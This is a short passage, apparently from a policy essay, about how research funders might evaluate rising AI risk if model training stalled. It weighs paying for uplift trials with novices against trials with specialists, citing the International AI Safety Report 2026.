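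If progress in training slowed sharply, funding would matter for a different reason. The best models would stay in use for years while people kept improving the scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning around them. Those improvements would be the main way existing models became more dangerous, and commercial developers would measure them carefully only where customers pay.

Large trials of novices are worth their cost only if novices gain the most from models. Otherwise the money would be better spent on trials with specialists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the question of who gains most as open, so a funder could reasonably begin with a small trial that includes both groups.
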